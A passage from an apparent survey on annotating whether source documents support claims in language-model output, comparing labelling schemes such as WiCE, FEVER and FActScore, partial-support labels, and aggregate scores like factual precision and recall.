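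The share of subclaims that needed inference, 52.8% (67 of 127), is probably too high for Wikipedia as a whole, because Kamoi and colleagues' last filter before annotation removed the easiest 45% of the sentences that reached it. If none of those needed inference, the share before that filter would have been somewhat under 30%, which is still far too many to treat as exceptions. A rule that accepted only explicit statements would no longer count over half of the subclaims in the sample as supported.

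### How much an annotator may already know

A reader has to add something to a text to infer anything from it. FEVER's guidelines let annotators use common sense but not their own world knowledge, and provide a way to bring in missing facts. For example, Wikipedia gives Colin Firth's birthday as 10 September. To refute the claim that he is a Gemini, the annotator adds a sentence from the article on Gemini, which gives the sign's dates as 21 May to 21 June. Anyone who checks the label later can see both facts behind it.

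This makes the reasoning visible, but the reasoning can still be flawed. Another worked example, for the claim "John McCain is a conservative", combines a sentence about his Republican presidential nomination with one that gives the party's ideology as conservatism. The guidelines list this pair under "Refuted by", presumably a misprint, since the two sentences together favour the claim. They still don't prove it, because parties sometimes nominate people who don't share their ideology.

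Walden and colleagues use a different rule, which lets annotators rely on common sense but not on their own knowledge. Annotators may conclude that someone who wears reading glasses has trouble with their sight, but they may not credit the detail that London is in England unless one of the selected sentences contains it. Nearly every adult knows both things, so the distinction can't depend on how widely known a fact is. A better test might be whether a source could plausibly be expected to state the fact. An encyclopedia states where London is, but few sources explain what reading glasses are for.

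WiCE's annotators evidently used background knowledge. A reader who has never heard of the Busby Babes, Manchester United's team of the 1950s, cannot tell from the nickname who beat Arsenal. Masano and colleagues also permit background knowledge but give such cases a separate label. When annotators can search beyond a single document, FEVER's method seems the best of these because they can make the inference and record the fact it depends on, though each missing fact requires an extra search. When the document is fixed, such as one cited web page, the added sentence comes from outside the reference, so annotators should record it separately from the support that the page provides on its own.

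### Silence and contradiction

A subclaim can lack support because the document doesn't contain the information, contradicts the subclaim, or contradicts itself. WiCE and FActScore give the first two cases the same label, but Factcheck-Bench separates them. It counts a passage as refuting a subclaim only if the passage mentions the same event and contains a clear opposite fact. A passage that contains nothing about the fact is irrelevant.

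Min and colleagues' sample of 30 unsupported PerplexityAI statements includes both contradictions and cases where Wikipedia is silent. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the statement. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but Wikipedia gives the date as November 2020. The paper labels another seven "page-level contradiction", but these are really cases of silence. One statement put the actress Julia Faye in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. Another said the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, which his page doesn't mention.

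How much an omission counts against a statement depends on what the document would normally include. A film's page usually lists its main cast, so Faye's absence is decent evidence that she had no large role. Biographies often leave out charitable donations, so a missing donation is much weaker evidence that it never happened. An annotator who treats both omissions as contradictions is making an unstated assumption about how complete the page is.

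Contradiction is harder to judge than it looks because, as Masano and colleagues point out, the annotator must first find a statement that differs from the claim and then decide whether both could be true. Two different dates for the same event can't both be right. But in one of their examples, the claim was that producers make *mentaiko*, a seasoned fish product, from the milt of Alaska pollock, and the evidence described making it from the roe. This refutes the claim only if nobody also makes it from milt, which the evidence leaves open. FEVER's guidelines have the same requirement. A different birthplace refutes a claim, because people have only one, but a different job doesn't. Even a plain refutation therefore requires some knowledge of the world.

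Outright contradictions are rare when annotators see only a few retrieved texts. Masano and colleagues' dataset has 28,147 pairs of a claim from a Japanese language model's output and a text that might bear on it. Only 369 pairs (1.3%) have one of the two refutation labels, while two thirds are labelled "not enough information". Min and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, could search all of Wikipedia, where they could much more easily find a sentence with the correct date or prize.

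### Why silence is the hardest verdict to establish

To show that a document supports or contradicts a subclaim, an annotator needs to find only one adequate set of sentences. To report that the document is silent, the annotator must judge that no sentence or combination of sentences in it supports or contradicts the subclaim. The evidence for a WiCE claim averages about 120 sentences, which can form 7,140 pairs and 280,840 sets of three. Nobody checks these one by one. The annotator reads the document, remembers what might be relevant and decides that nothing in it is enough. Unlike an annotator who marks a subclaim supported, one who reports silence has no evidence to point to, so a careless reading is hard to detect.

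When the reference is an encyclopedia, annotators can't read all of it. FEVER's annotators were told to use NotEnoughInfo only if no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim, but they were also advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each one. In Min and colleagues' sample of 30 statements, three turned out to have support that the annotators had missed, typically because they had looked at the subject's own page and the supporting sentence was on another. For example, Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul* includes Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but his biography doesn't mention the paper.

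To measure how much evidence their annotators overlooked, Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence for a sample of claims. The ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the experts' sentences, though 95% of the sentences they selected were in the experts' set. Their verdicts were rarely wrong. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves, they found only four wrong labels. The annotators scored low mostly on claims such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which the expert added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of films, when one would have been enough. Missing a sentence does the most harm when it is the only evidence available.

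### Documents that contradict themselves

None of these labelling schemes has a category for inconsistent documents. For example, one Wikipedia page described Pakistan's economy as the 41st largest in the world and another as the 42nd, so each figure has one page that supports it and one that refutes it. Strict entailment doesn't resolve the conflict, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement, and the two pages together would therefore support any subclaim.

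Min and colleagues assume that the reference doesn't conflict with itself, which is roughly true of biographies on Wikipedia. But in one of their 30 cases, it did. PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had brought its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, various awards for a debut. Wikipedia contained almost the same sentence, but also a table with a single award. The statement counted as not supported, and Min and colleagues considered the table accurate. They may be right about the awards, but this is a judgement about truth rather than support, since the page also contained the statement. Wang and colleagues make this kind of judgement more openly. When passages conflict, they consider which source is more reliable and look for further information. To measure only support, it would be enough to record both passages and flag the conflict.

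### Choosing the evidence sentences

Annotators usually record which sentences led them to their verdict, and they often choose different ones for good reasons. If an article gives the date of an opening in its headline and again in its last paragraph, either is enough to support a subclaim about the date. WiCE therefore keeps each worker's selection as a separate set instead of merging them. When workers agreed that a subclaim was supported, they all chose exactly the same sentences in 56% of cases, compared with 34% for partially supported subclaims.

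The number of acceptable sets grows quickly for a whole claim, because each one combines a sufficient set from every subclaim. If one subclaim has two sufficient sets and another has three, there are up to six ways to support both. Kamoi and colleagues compare a system's selection with every acceptable set and count only the best match, so a system isn't penalised for choosing one acceptable set, such as the headline, when a worker chose another, such as the last paragraph.

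A set of evidence sentences also has to be complete. About 17% of FEVER claims need several sentences in combination, and it is easy to leave one out. An example in FEVER's guidelines seems to do this. For the claim that George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732, the guidelines present one sentence as sufficient by itself, but as printed it describes him as a politician and soldier and gives the dates of his presidency, not his year of birth. In the 227 examples that Thorne and colleagues checked, correct labels with insufficient evidence were more common than wrong labels.

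Walden and colleagues have annotators choose up to three sentences with the strongest evidence for or against a claim, then score the claim on those sentences alone, even if the rest of the document contains a missing detail. This makes each score easy to check, but a claim that needs more than three sentences can't receive full support. A poor selection also lowers the score of a claim that the document supports. Selecting well takes some care, because when a claim needed more than one sentence from a cited source, those sentences were on average nearly nine sentences apart.

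### A different reference, a different verdict

If one document doesn't address a subclaim, others still might. When Min and colleagues widened the reference from Wikipedia to the whole web, three of their 30 unsupported ChatGPT statements gained support. Factcheck-Bench started from a much narrower reference, and the effect was larger. Its five retrieved passages left 222 of 661 subclaims undecided. After searching by hand, annotators judged 125 of those true and 76 false, and could not settle the other 21.

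The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the questions and subjects differ, but they fit the expectation that a narrow reference leaves out more true statements than a broad one. In Factcheck-Bench, false subclaims were also harder to settle. Annotators needed a manual search for 76 of the 159 false subclaims (48%), compared with about 26% of the true ones. One likely reason is that people seldom write down that an invented event did not happen. Wang and colleagues mention the question of whether Aristotle used a laptop, which historians have had no reason to address.

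Walden and colleagues used Wikipedia both as the text being checked and as the reference. They checked the introductions of biographies against the rest of the same article, and the rest of the article against the sources it cites. GPT-4o-mini, which did nearly all the labelling, found that 19% of the subclaims in introductions had no support there, often dates and places of birth or death, and that 27% of the subclaims in the body had no support in the cited sources. The study covers only sources that are freely available online, so a fact can count as unsupported even if a cited printed book contains it. The 1,485 people in the study include everyone in FActScore's human-labelled data, so a statement about one of them can be supported by Wikipedia but not by any source that a reader could open from the page.

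### Proposals for finer labels

Three recent proposals are meant to record more than whether a document supports a subclaim. Walden and colleagues replace the labels with a scale from -1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported), in steps of 0.1. In one of their examples, the claim that the art historian Margaret Rose Vendryes gave a lecture in 2015 scores 0.5. The source is an announcement that she will lecture on "Thursday, February 5", without a year. February 5 fell on a Thursday in 2015, but also in 2009, so 0.5 seems reasonable.

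However, the scale mixes probability with partial truth. A score of 0 means that a claim is equally likely to be true or false, while scores between 0 and 1 are for claims that are partly true with some evidence missing. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the source confirms half of a claim or that it makes the whole claim fairly likely. The negative scores are also unclear. One example gives -0.7 to the claim that Alain Rimbert directed a short film called *Methane Momma*, because the source describes a poem of that name by somebody else. A film and a poem can share a title, so the source seems to leave the claim unaddressed rather than refute it.

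Most scores were close to 0 or 1, which suggests that a few labels would have captured most of the information. People labelled only a pilot set of 160 claims, so the study can't show whether human annotators would make good use of all 21 values over a large dataset.

Masano and colleagues keep separate categories but add two, "inferentially supported" and "inferentially refuted", for cases that depend on implicit inference or background knowledge. The claim about the peak of Tenpyo culture is inferentially supported. Another claim says that the Great Fire of Meireki burned down Edo, and its source describes the loss of many residences and the main enclosure of Edo Castle. Read literally, this claim is also inferentially supported, but annotators who took "burned down" as a figure of speech could call it fully supported.

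The label for inferred support is useful because it lets people using the data choose whether to count such inferences as support. It covers 2,231 pairs, compared with 5,781 that are fully supported, and counting them raises the share of supported pairs from 21% to 28%. The label for inferred refutation is much less useful because it covers only 134 pairs. Both labels require annotators to decide how large an inference to accept. The guidelines are vague about this, and the annotators often disagreed.

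Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, propose classifying support by how an answer relates to its source. Their candidate categories include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on an additional assumption. For example, a report gives an invented company's total revenue as $847.2 million. One commercial AI system repeated the figure, another rounded it to "over $847 million", and a third called it "revenue", which assumes that the user meant total revenue. All three answers could be labelled "supported", but the assumption is worth a second look, unlike the exact copy. The difference is greater for a question such as whether the company is doing well, which no sentence in the report answers directly.

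Sarkar and colleagues have planned a taxonomy but have no annotated data yet. They acknowledge that annotators may be unable to apply very fine distinctions consistently, and that almost any inference can be said to rest on a hidden assumption. They want the smallest set of categories that people can tell apart and readers find useful.

For now, it seems sensible to ask annotators for a verdict, the evidence sentences, and a yes or no on whether they had to infer anything. These three answers give most of the information in Masano and colleagues' extra labels. Specialists can then sort a sample by type of inference, as Kamoi and colleagues did with their 127 subclaims, so annotators don't have to tell deduction from induction for every subclaim.

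## What "partially supported" means

Annotators use the label "partially supported" both when the source supports only part of a statement and when it addresses the whole statement but is too weak to establish it. Anyone correcting the text needs to know which case applies, because an unsupported part can be fixed by cutting or replacing a few words, while weak evidence requires a more cautious statement or a better source.

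### Missing parts and weak evidence

Wang and colleagues illustrate the label with the claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX. Their evidence is a sentence that calls him the CEO of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. It fully establishes that he is the CEO but doesn't mention the other two roles. Splitting the claim into three subclaims makes the label unnecessary, since one is supported and the other two are not.

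Splitting doesn't help with a statement that is too strong for its source. *SemanticCite* (2025), which describes a system for checking citations, gives the example "Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in cardiovascular disease risk". The source reports a reduction of up to 50% in some studies and adds that results vary. It covers every part of the statement, but with less certainty. If the writer hedges the statement to "exercise may halve the risk", the same source fully supports it. A vague version, such as "exercise greatly reduces the risk", is harder to label because the label depends on what "greatly" means. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark that checks reviewers' comments against the scientific papers they discuss, has a separate label, "Not Determined", for claims too vague to verify.

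*Peerify* also has a "Partially Supported" label. Its example is a reviewer's statement that a method "outperforms all baselines" (the rival methods used for comparison), when the reviewed paper shows that it outperforms most of them. A single baseline that does better makes the statement false, so the claim is refuted rather than partially supported. One could say the same about the exercise example, since a guaranteed result can't vary.

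Evidence can also be weak without any exaggeration. The annotation guidelines in *MedCite* (2025), a study of citations in medical answers, allow an article about a class of treatments to count as partial support for a statement about one member of that class. For example, an article might report that a class of drugs usually lowers blood pressure, while the answer says this about one drug in the class. The article gives some reason to believe the whole statement but doesn't fully confirm any separate part of it.

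### Highlighting the unsupported words

WiCE bases the label on which words lack support. For each subclaim, workers choose either "Supported" or "Partially Supported / Not Supported". A worker who chooses the second option then highlights the unsupported words. If the worker highlights every word, the subclaim is labeled not supported, and otherwise partially supported. Kamoi and colleagues then take a majority vote of the five workers' labels. If two are partial support, two are no support and one is full support, the result is partial support.

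In the invented subclaim "The Harlow Street footbridge was the city's first reinforced-concrete bridge," a worker would probably highlight "the city's first," which shows an editor exactly what to remove. The procedure works much less well when a worker finds the evidence for a whole statement weak, because the worker then has to highlight everything, highlight nothing, or pick one word to mark as the problem.

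The rule can also cause an invented statement to be labeled partially supported. The passage about the footbridge confirms that the bridge exists but doesn't mention a prize. If a worker highlights "won a national engineering prize" and leaves the bridge's name unhighlighted, the subclaim counts as partially supported, even though the passage confirms nothing that the subclaim asserts about the bridge. To avoid this, workers need to know that the subject's name doesn't count as information.

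In the development set, partially supported subclaims average 13 tokens (roughly, words), of which 3.3, or 25.2%, are unsupported. In a typical case, then, most of the wording is supported and only a short phrase is not. These averages come from only 124 subclaims. Kamoi and colleagues combined the highlights of all workers who had chosen partial support, which raises the number of unsupported tokens. They also dropped a quarter of the partially supported subclaims because a worker's highlights differed from the combined set by more than three tokens. This probably lowers the average number of unsupported tokens, since highlights of one to three tokens are unlikely to differ by that much.

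### The argument for two labels

FActScore has no middle label for relevant statements, and Min and colleagues give a reason for this. Spelled out, their argument has four steps:

1. What counts as partial support is a matter of opinion, so annotators may often disagree about it.
2. Partial support arises because the units are too large. A sentence contains several pieces of information, and the source backs only some of them.
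3. A subclaim with a single piece of information has no parts that a source could back separately.
4. Annotators who judge such subclaims therefore need only two labels.

Min and colleagues offer no measurements for the claim about disagreement, but later data make it plausible. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) examined answers that 45 systems submitted to a public evaluation of language models combined with search. Human judges and GPT-4o labelled the same 6,742 pairs of answer sentences and cited passages. The humans chose partial support for 1,652 pairs (25%) and GPT-4o for 2,421 (36%). For example, one sentence said that Taylor Swift had become "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices" as she matured. The cited passage quotes a source calling her "way less naive" after a breakup. GPT-4o labelled this partial support,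 and the human judge no support.

But removing the middle label doesn't remove such borderline cases. When Min and colleagues examined disagreements between their own annotators, who didn't have that label, they attributed 11% to how strictly people judged and another 16% to whether a likely inference was good enough. One disputed subclaim was that a building was the first in Edmonton with a LEED certificate, an award for green construction. Wikipedia describes it as the city's first project to achieve LEED *Gold*, a specific level of that award. One annotator could reasonably accept the subclaim and another reject it. With two labels, annotators have one boundary to disagree about instead of two, but they have to count a case that would have fitted the middle label as a full success or a full failure.

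The second step, that partial support comes from large units, is right about the SpaceX claim but wrong about the medical one. The medical claim is about a single drug and can't usefully be split further, but the evidence for it is still incomplete. The third step depends on what the splitter produces. For their score, Min and colleagues explicitly assume that it is "undebatable" whether the source supports a given subclaim, which is roughly true of plain facts such as dates, jobs and places.

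### Would finer splitting have removed the middle label?

The best evidence against the argument comes from WiCE, where 18.2% of the development set's subclaims (about 173 of 949) were still partially supported after splitting. The figure for whole claims was 54.7%, so splitting removed most of the partial support, but far from all of it.

Finer splitting would probably have eliminated some of the remaining cases. The workers who checked the splits were instructed not to report a subclaim merely because it could be split further. One example of a good split in their instructions includes the subclaim that Starbucks had announced that its first store would be "on the shores of the world-famous Doctor's Cave Beach". A source could confirm the location without calling the beach famous, or describe the store without mentioning an announcement. FActScore's splitter would probably have divided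 this subclaim into several.

Other cases would have remained partially supported however the claim was split. For example, no split of "the first LEED-certified building in Edmonton" separates having any LEED certificate from having a gold one. Words such as "guarantees", "all" and "again" affect the meaning of a whole statement, so they can't become subclaims of their own.

The 18.2% also depends on how WiCE was made. Tied votes were counted as partial support, and a worker who left the subject's name unhighlighted produced the same label. Filtering out easy sentences before annotation also raised the share. If the removed sentences had no partially supported subclaims and split into about as many subclaims as the rest, the share before filtering would have been about 10%. Nobody has split the partially supported subclaims more finely and relabelled them, so the number due to coarse splitting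 is unknown.

Some recent projects still use a middle label, even for very small units. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-generated legal answers, two annotators with legal training labelled 148 "atomic" assertions and could mark them as partially supported. *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary answers, uses only two labels. It counts a claim as supported if a reader can reasonably infer it from the cited excerpts, and as unsupported otherwise. Two labels seem adequate for biographical facts, but they suit medicine and law less well because the strength of a statement there often matters as much as its subject.

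### When several sources each back a part

Partial support has a different role when an answer cites several pages for one sentence. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) studied four commercial search engines that answer in prose with citations. Annotators judged whether each citation gave full, partial or no support to the whole sentence. If a sentence had several citations, they also judged whether the pages together fully supported it, normally answering only yes or no.

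One example is a sentence that lists better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol among the benefits of cycling. One cited page mentions only cardiovascular health and the other only cholesterol. Each page partially supports the sentence, and together they fully support it. Liu and colleagues therefore count both as good citations, since a search engine shouldn't lose points for combining sources. Neither citation would count as good if both pages left out cholesterol, because the sentence would lack full support, or if a third cited page covered both benefits by itself.

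Sometimes no available source supports part of a sentence. *CiteEval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate citations, gives the example of a sentence saying that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can direct traffic. The cited page supports the claim about hubs, but none of the retrieved pages supports the claim about switches, which presumably came from the model's training. *CiteEval* argues that such a sentence should never receive the top rating, even with the best possible citation, because the reader can't check all of it. Annotators can mark the unsourced part with the citation number 0, which records both that there is a gap and where it came from.

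Definitions differ most when a source supports one part of a statement and contradicts another. Suppose a model writes that the Harlow Street footbridge opened in June 1931, but the source gives May 1931. The table shows how this sentence as a whole is labeled under several schemes.

| Scheme | Resulting label |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, definition in the paper | Partial support, which includes contradicted parts |
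| Liu and colleagues, guidelines given to annotators | A separate option for citations that both support and refute the statement |
| Wang and colleagues | Partial support or refutation, since the sentence fits both definitions |
| Walden and colleagues | Partially refuted, with a score below zero |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Partially supported, with "June" highlighted |

Even within the study by Liu and colleagues, the published definition of partial support differs from the annotators' guidelines. The guidelines reserve the label for cases where information is missing from the source. This is the better rule because a reader can look elsewhere for a missing detail, but has reason to distrust a sentence if the source contradicts part of it.

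### Marking the longest supported part

Annotators can delete words from a statement until the source fully supports what remains, instead of labelling the statement. Mittal, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Faithfulness Using the Longest Supported Subsequence*, collected 15,000 annotations of this kind for Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite. The remaining words didn't have to be adjacent or grammatical, and annotators left the answer empty if the page supported nothing. They then wrote a grammatical version of the remaining words and rated the original sentence's support from 1 to 5.

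One sentence described Chiang C. Mei as a Taiwanese academic and politician born on 1 December 1949. The source gives a birth date in April 1935 and describes a professor at MIT, without mentioning politics. The supported part, left after deletions, was "Chiang C. Mei is a academic". This result doesn't show that the source contradicts the deleted birth date but simply doesn't mention the deleted political career.

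Three people annotated each of the 2,000 test sentences. All three produced the same text in 38% of cases, two agreed in 34%, and all three differed in 28% (described in the paper's text as about a quarter). After the grammatical repairs, the last figure was 31%. When there was no majority, another annotator chose among the three versions.

This is a strict test, because leaving in a single extra "the" counts as a difference. But many of the sentences are fully supported, so the annotator only has to leave them alone. Agreement is probably lower on the partially supported ones, since people are likely to agree more often on the easy cases. The ratings suggest that people agree more on how much of a sentence is supported than on which words to keep. The share of words left after the deletions had a correlation of about 0.86 with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of this correlation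 is built in, though, because annotators made the deletions and gave the rating in the same task.

Deletion also can't weaken a claim, only remove it, however careful the annotators are. For example, deleting words from "Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in cardiovascular disease risk" can't turn it into "up to 50% in some studies". Deleting "may" or "almost" can even make a statement stronger. Mittal and colleagues' method therefore works well for recording parts of a statement that are missing from the reference, but poorly for recording overstatement.

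### Folding three labels into two

Many studies collect separate labels for full, partial and no support, then merge two of them when reporting results. Kamoi and colleagues combine partial support with no support when they test automatic checkers, because the older entailment models they test have no category for partial support. *GANDR* merges the same two labels to measure how well its software flags assertions that need attention. This suits the purpose, since a lawyer would want to see a partially supported assertion too. Wang and colleagues instead merge partial with full support in one of their tests, after finding that one of the models hardly ever predicted partial support.

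The choice of how to count partial support can change a score by more than many of the differences between systems. The table recalculates the share of supported items from published label counts. Its middle column gives partial support half a point, as Thakur and colleagues do.

| Labelled items | Partial counts as unsupported | Partial counts as half | Partial counts as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
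| WiCE subclaims, development set | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| TREC 2024 sentence–passage pairs, human labels | 41% | 53% | 65% |
| The same TREC pairs, GPT-4o labels | 46% | 64% | 82% |

The gap between the human judges and GPT-4o is about 5 percentage points when partial support counts as failure and 17 when it counts as success. The same comparison of checkers can therefore look reassuring or worrying depending only on how partial support is counted.

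Counting partial support as "not supported" hides the size of the error. A subclaim with one wrong word scores the same as a complete invention, so a model that gets small details wrong looks as bad as one that makes up whole events. It also removes information an editor could use. Wang and colleagues' annotators could correct a claim by deleting all of it, deleting a phrase or replacing a phrase. A "partially supported" label indicates that one of the smaller corrections may be enough.

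Counting "partially supported" claims as supported is riskier, especially when that label includes exaggeration. *InsightRAG* (2026), a study of AI-written scientific surveys, had a model judge 74 pairs of a claim and a cited paper. Its prompt labels a claim partially supported if the paper supports only part of it or if the claim overstates the paper. The reported rate of "Supported" claims includes partially supported ones, so a survey could exaggerate every source it cites and still score 100%.

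Giving a partially supported subclaim half a point avoids both extremes, but the value is arbitrary. By word count, the average partially supported subclaim in WiCE is about three quarters supported, and the remaining quarter may be the only part a reader cares about. Publishing the counts for all three labels is safer, because readers can combine them later but can't separate counts that were already merged.

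## From subclaim labels to a verdict on the whole

A reader deciding whether to trust a sentence, or a researcher comparing two models, usually wants one result rather than a list of labels. The rule for combining the labels matters because the same text can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### WiCE's rule for whole claims

Kamoi and colleagues never asked their workers for a verdict on a whole claim. They calculated it from the subclaim labels:

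- If every subclaim is supported, the claim is supported.
- If every subclaim is not supported, the claim is not supported.
- Any other combination makes the claim partially supported.

The table shows how this changes the label shares in the development set. The last row gives the shares expected if every claim had three subclaims and their labels were independent.

| | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
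|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaims | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |
| Claims | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Claims, if labels were independent | 17% | 81% | 2% |

Far fewer claims than subclaims are supported, because a single weak subclaim moves a claim into the middle category. But the drop is much smaller than it would be if subclaims were supported independently of each other. In that case, a claim with three subclaims would be fully supported about 17% of the time (0.558 × 0.558 × 0.558), and the actual share is nearly twice that. Even if every claim had only two subclaims, the fewest that WiCE allows, the expected share would still be lower than the actual one, at 31%.

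So the labels within a claim tend to match, which makes sense because all the subclaims are judged against the same cited pages. A page probably covers most of the sentence if it is about the right event, and none of it otherwise. Each worker also labelled all the subclaims of a claim in one sitting, so a lenient or careless worker could push several labels the same way, though the majority vote limits this. The labels probably matched even more closely before Kamoi and colleagues removed the claims in which a model had classified every subclaim as supported.

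The middle label is much vaguer for a claim than for a subclaim. A claim with five supported subclaims out of six gets the same label as a claim with one out of six. Longer claims are also more likely to get this label, because they have more subclaims that could differ in support.

### Factual precision

Min and colleagues give each response a percentage instead of a category. This percentage, called factual precision, is *s* / *n* for a response with *s* supported subclaims out of *n*. A model's FActScore is its average factual precision over all the prompts it answered. Each response counts equally, whatever its length. If one response has 9 supported subclaims out of 10 and another has 20 out of 40, their average precision is 70%, but only 58% of the 50 subclaims are supported.

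The definition assumes that the labels are undisputed, the source is consistent, and all subclaims are equally important. The last assumption is doubtful even for biographies, since a wrong profession misleads a reader more than a wrong middle name.

A precision score also depends on the splitter and the checker, so it has no fixed meaning as a pass mark. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rescored biographies by ten models, using freely available models for both steps. GPT-4's biographies scored 50%, compared with 73% and 60% in the two automatic set-ups that Min and colleagues had published. The order of the models hardly changed, with only GPT-4 and ChatGPT swapping places in one of the older set-ups. Precision is therefore fairly safe for ranking models scored by the same procedure, but a rule such as "accept any answer above 60%" would be arbitrary.

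### Two responses with the same precision

Consider two responses, one with 9 supported subclaims out of 10 and the other with 27 out of 30.

| | Shorter response | Longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 90% | 90% |
| Supported under the conjunctive rule | No | No |
| Supported subclaims | 9 | 27 |
| Unsupported subclaims | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that a response of this length has no unsupported subclaim, at 90% per subclaim | 35% | 4% |

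Neither rule distinguishes between the two responses, although the longer one contains three times as much supported information and three times as many errors. A reader who will check every detail might prefer the longer response, but one who will copy the text into a leaflet might prefer the shorter.

The last row shows why the conjunctive rule is a poor way to compare texts of different lengths. If each subclaim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, about one in three responses with 10 subclaims will pass, but only one in 24 with 30 subclaims will, even though the model is equally reliable in both cases. The rule works better for single sentences, because they have few subclaims and a user may well want to know whether a citation backs the whole sentence.

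Precision also depends somewhat on length. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of the 183 people in FActScore at five lengths. They checked the biographies automatically against Wikipedia and then Google results. Precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

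The fall is only four points, but the number of errors grows much faster. ChatGPT's biographies in FActScore had about 35 subclaims per 150 words. At that density, a 100-word biography would contain about 23 subclaims and one error. A 500-word biography would contain about 117 subclaims and 11 errors, so almost none of that length would pass the conjunctive rule.

These calculations treat errors as independent, and Zhao and colleagues' data suggest that this is roughly right within one biography. When one subclaim was unsupported, the next was only slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), and there was no clear link between subclaims further apart. They also put an error into the opening sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue the biography. The later sentences were no less accurate than without the error. Their preferred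 explanation for the fall in precision is that the model runs out of well-learned facts and moves on to less certain ones.

This need not conflict with WiCE, where labels are clearly correlated, because Zhao and colleagues measured each error against the average for its own biography. Their correlation therefore leaves out any tendency for some whole biographies to be more accurate than others. The steep fall in precision that FActScore reports for little-known people suggests that this tendency is strong.

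### What a response leaves out

A model can raise its precision by writing less. Min and colleagues point out that FActScore doesn't penalize short responses or refusals, which it excludes from the average. They therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of subclaims alongside the score. For example, two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 subclaims and Vicuna's 46. Vicuna's biographies therefore contained about 18 supported subclaims on average, compared with about seven in Alpaca's, but also far more unsupported ones.

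Some omissions make a response misleading even if everything in it is supported. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that begins by saying she was queen, then recounts how she lost her place in the line of succession, and ends with her being declared illegitimate. It doesn't explain how she regained her place and came to the throne. The biography's precision is high, and no rule based only on its subclaims, including the conjunctive rule, could detect the gap.

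Detecting omissions requires a second list, of facts that the response should contain. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) builds one by retrieving documents on the subject and having a language model extract facts from them. Factual recall is the share of these facts that the response covers. A model also rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The paper rescales the two ratings to between 0 and 1 and combines them into a weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of all the facts. If three facts have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, a response that covers only the first has a recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 57%. In the paper's tests, models were generally better at covering the important facts than the full list.

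Recall depends even more on the reference than precision does, because the documents determine what counts as missing. Documents that are too narrow can distort both figures. In Jafari and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini's biographies of the same 183 people had a precision of only 13% and a recall of 9%, while GPT-4o's precision was above 90% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The difference between the models can't plausibly explain so large a gap. A more likely reason is that the retrieved material was thin, averaging 11 reference facts per person. In all of Jafari and colleagues' tests, most failed statements were absent from the evidence rather than contradicted by it.

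### Weighting subclaims by importance

Precision can be weighted in the same way, by dividing the total weight of the supported subclaims by the total weight of all subclaims. In the invented sentence about the Harlow Street footbridge, the designer and the opening date are supported, but "first of its kind" and the prize are not fully supported. With equal weights, precision is 50%. If the user had asked who designed the bridge, one might give that subclaim three times the weight of each of the others, which would raise precision to 67%. If the user had asked about prizes, giving the prize subclaim the triple weight instead would lower precision to 33%.

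Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much weighting subclaims equally can hide an important omission or error. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then produce two altered versions of every answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece falsified. One question asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The falsified answer began by calling him a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache, and left the rest of the paragraph unchanged.

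GPT-4o also split the answers, checked the subclaims and marked those that were vital to the question. The table gives the results for questions with a single correct answer.

| | Original answer | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision, all subclaims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Factual precision, vital subclaims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital subclaim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

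Ordinary precision fell by only six points when the answer to the question was wrong, because the paragraph still contained about 20 other subclaims. Applying the conjunctive rule to the vital subclaims alone (last row) separates the falsified answers from the originals far better, but it also fails 45% of the originals. Some of these must contain real errors, and the checker must have wrongly failed others, but the figures don't show how many of each.

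None of the three measures detects missing information. Answers without the key information did slightly better under the conjunctive rule, because an omitted statement can't be wrong. But recall, the share of vital reference facts that the answers covered, fell from 52% to 27%.

Vital subclaims are much harder to identify for open-ended requests. A request for a biography has no single correct answer, and it isn't obvious whether a person's birthplace matters more than a prize. GPT-4o marked about 11 of the 29 subclaims in an average open-ended answer as vital. With that many vital subclaims, 53% of the original answers failed the conjunctive rule, compared with 74% of the falsified ones.

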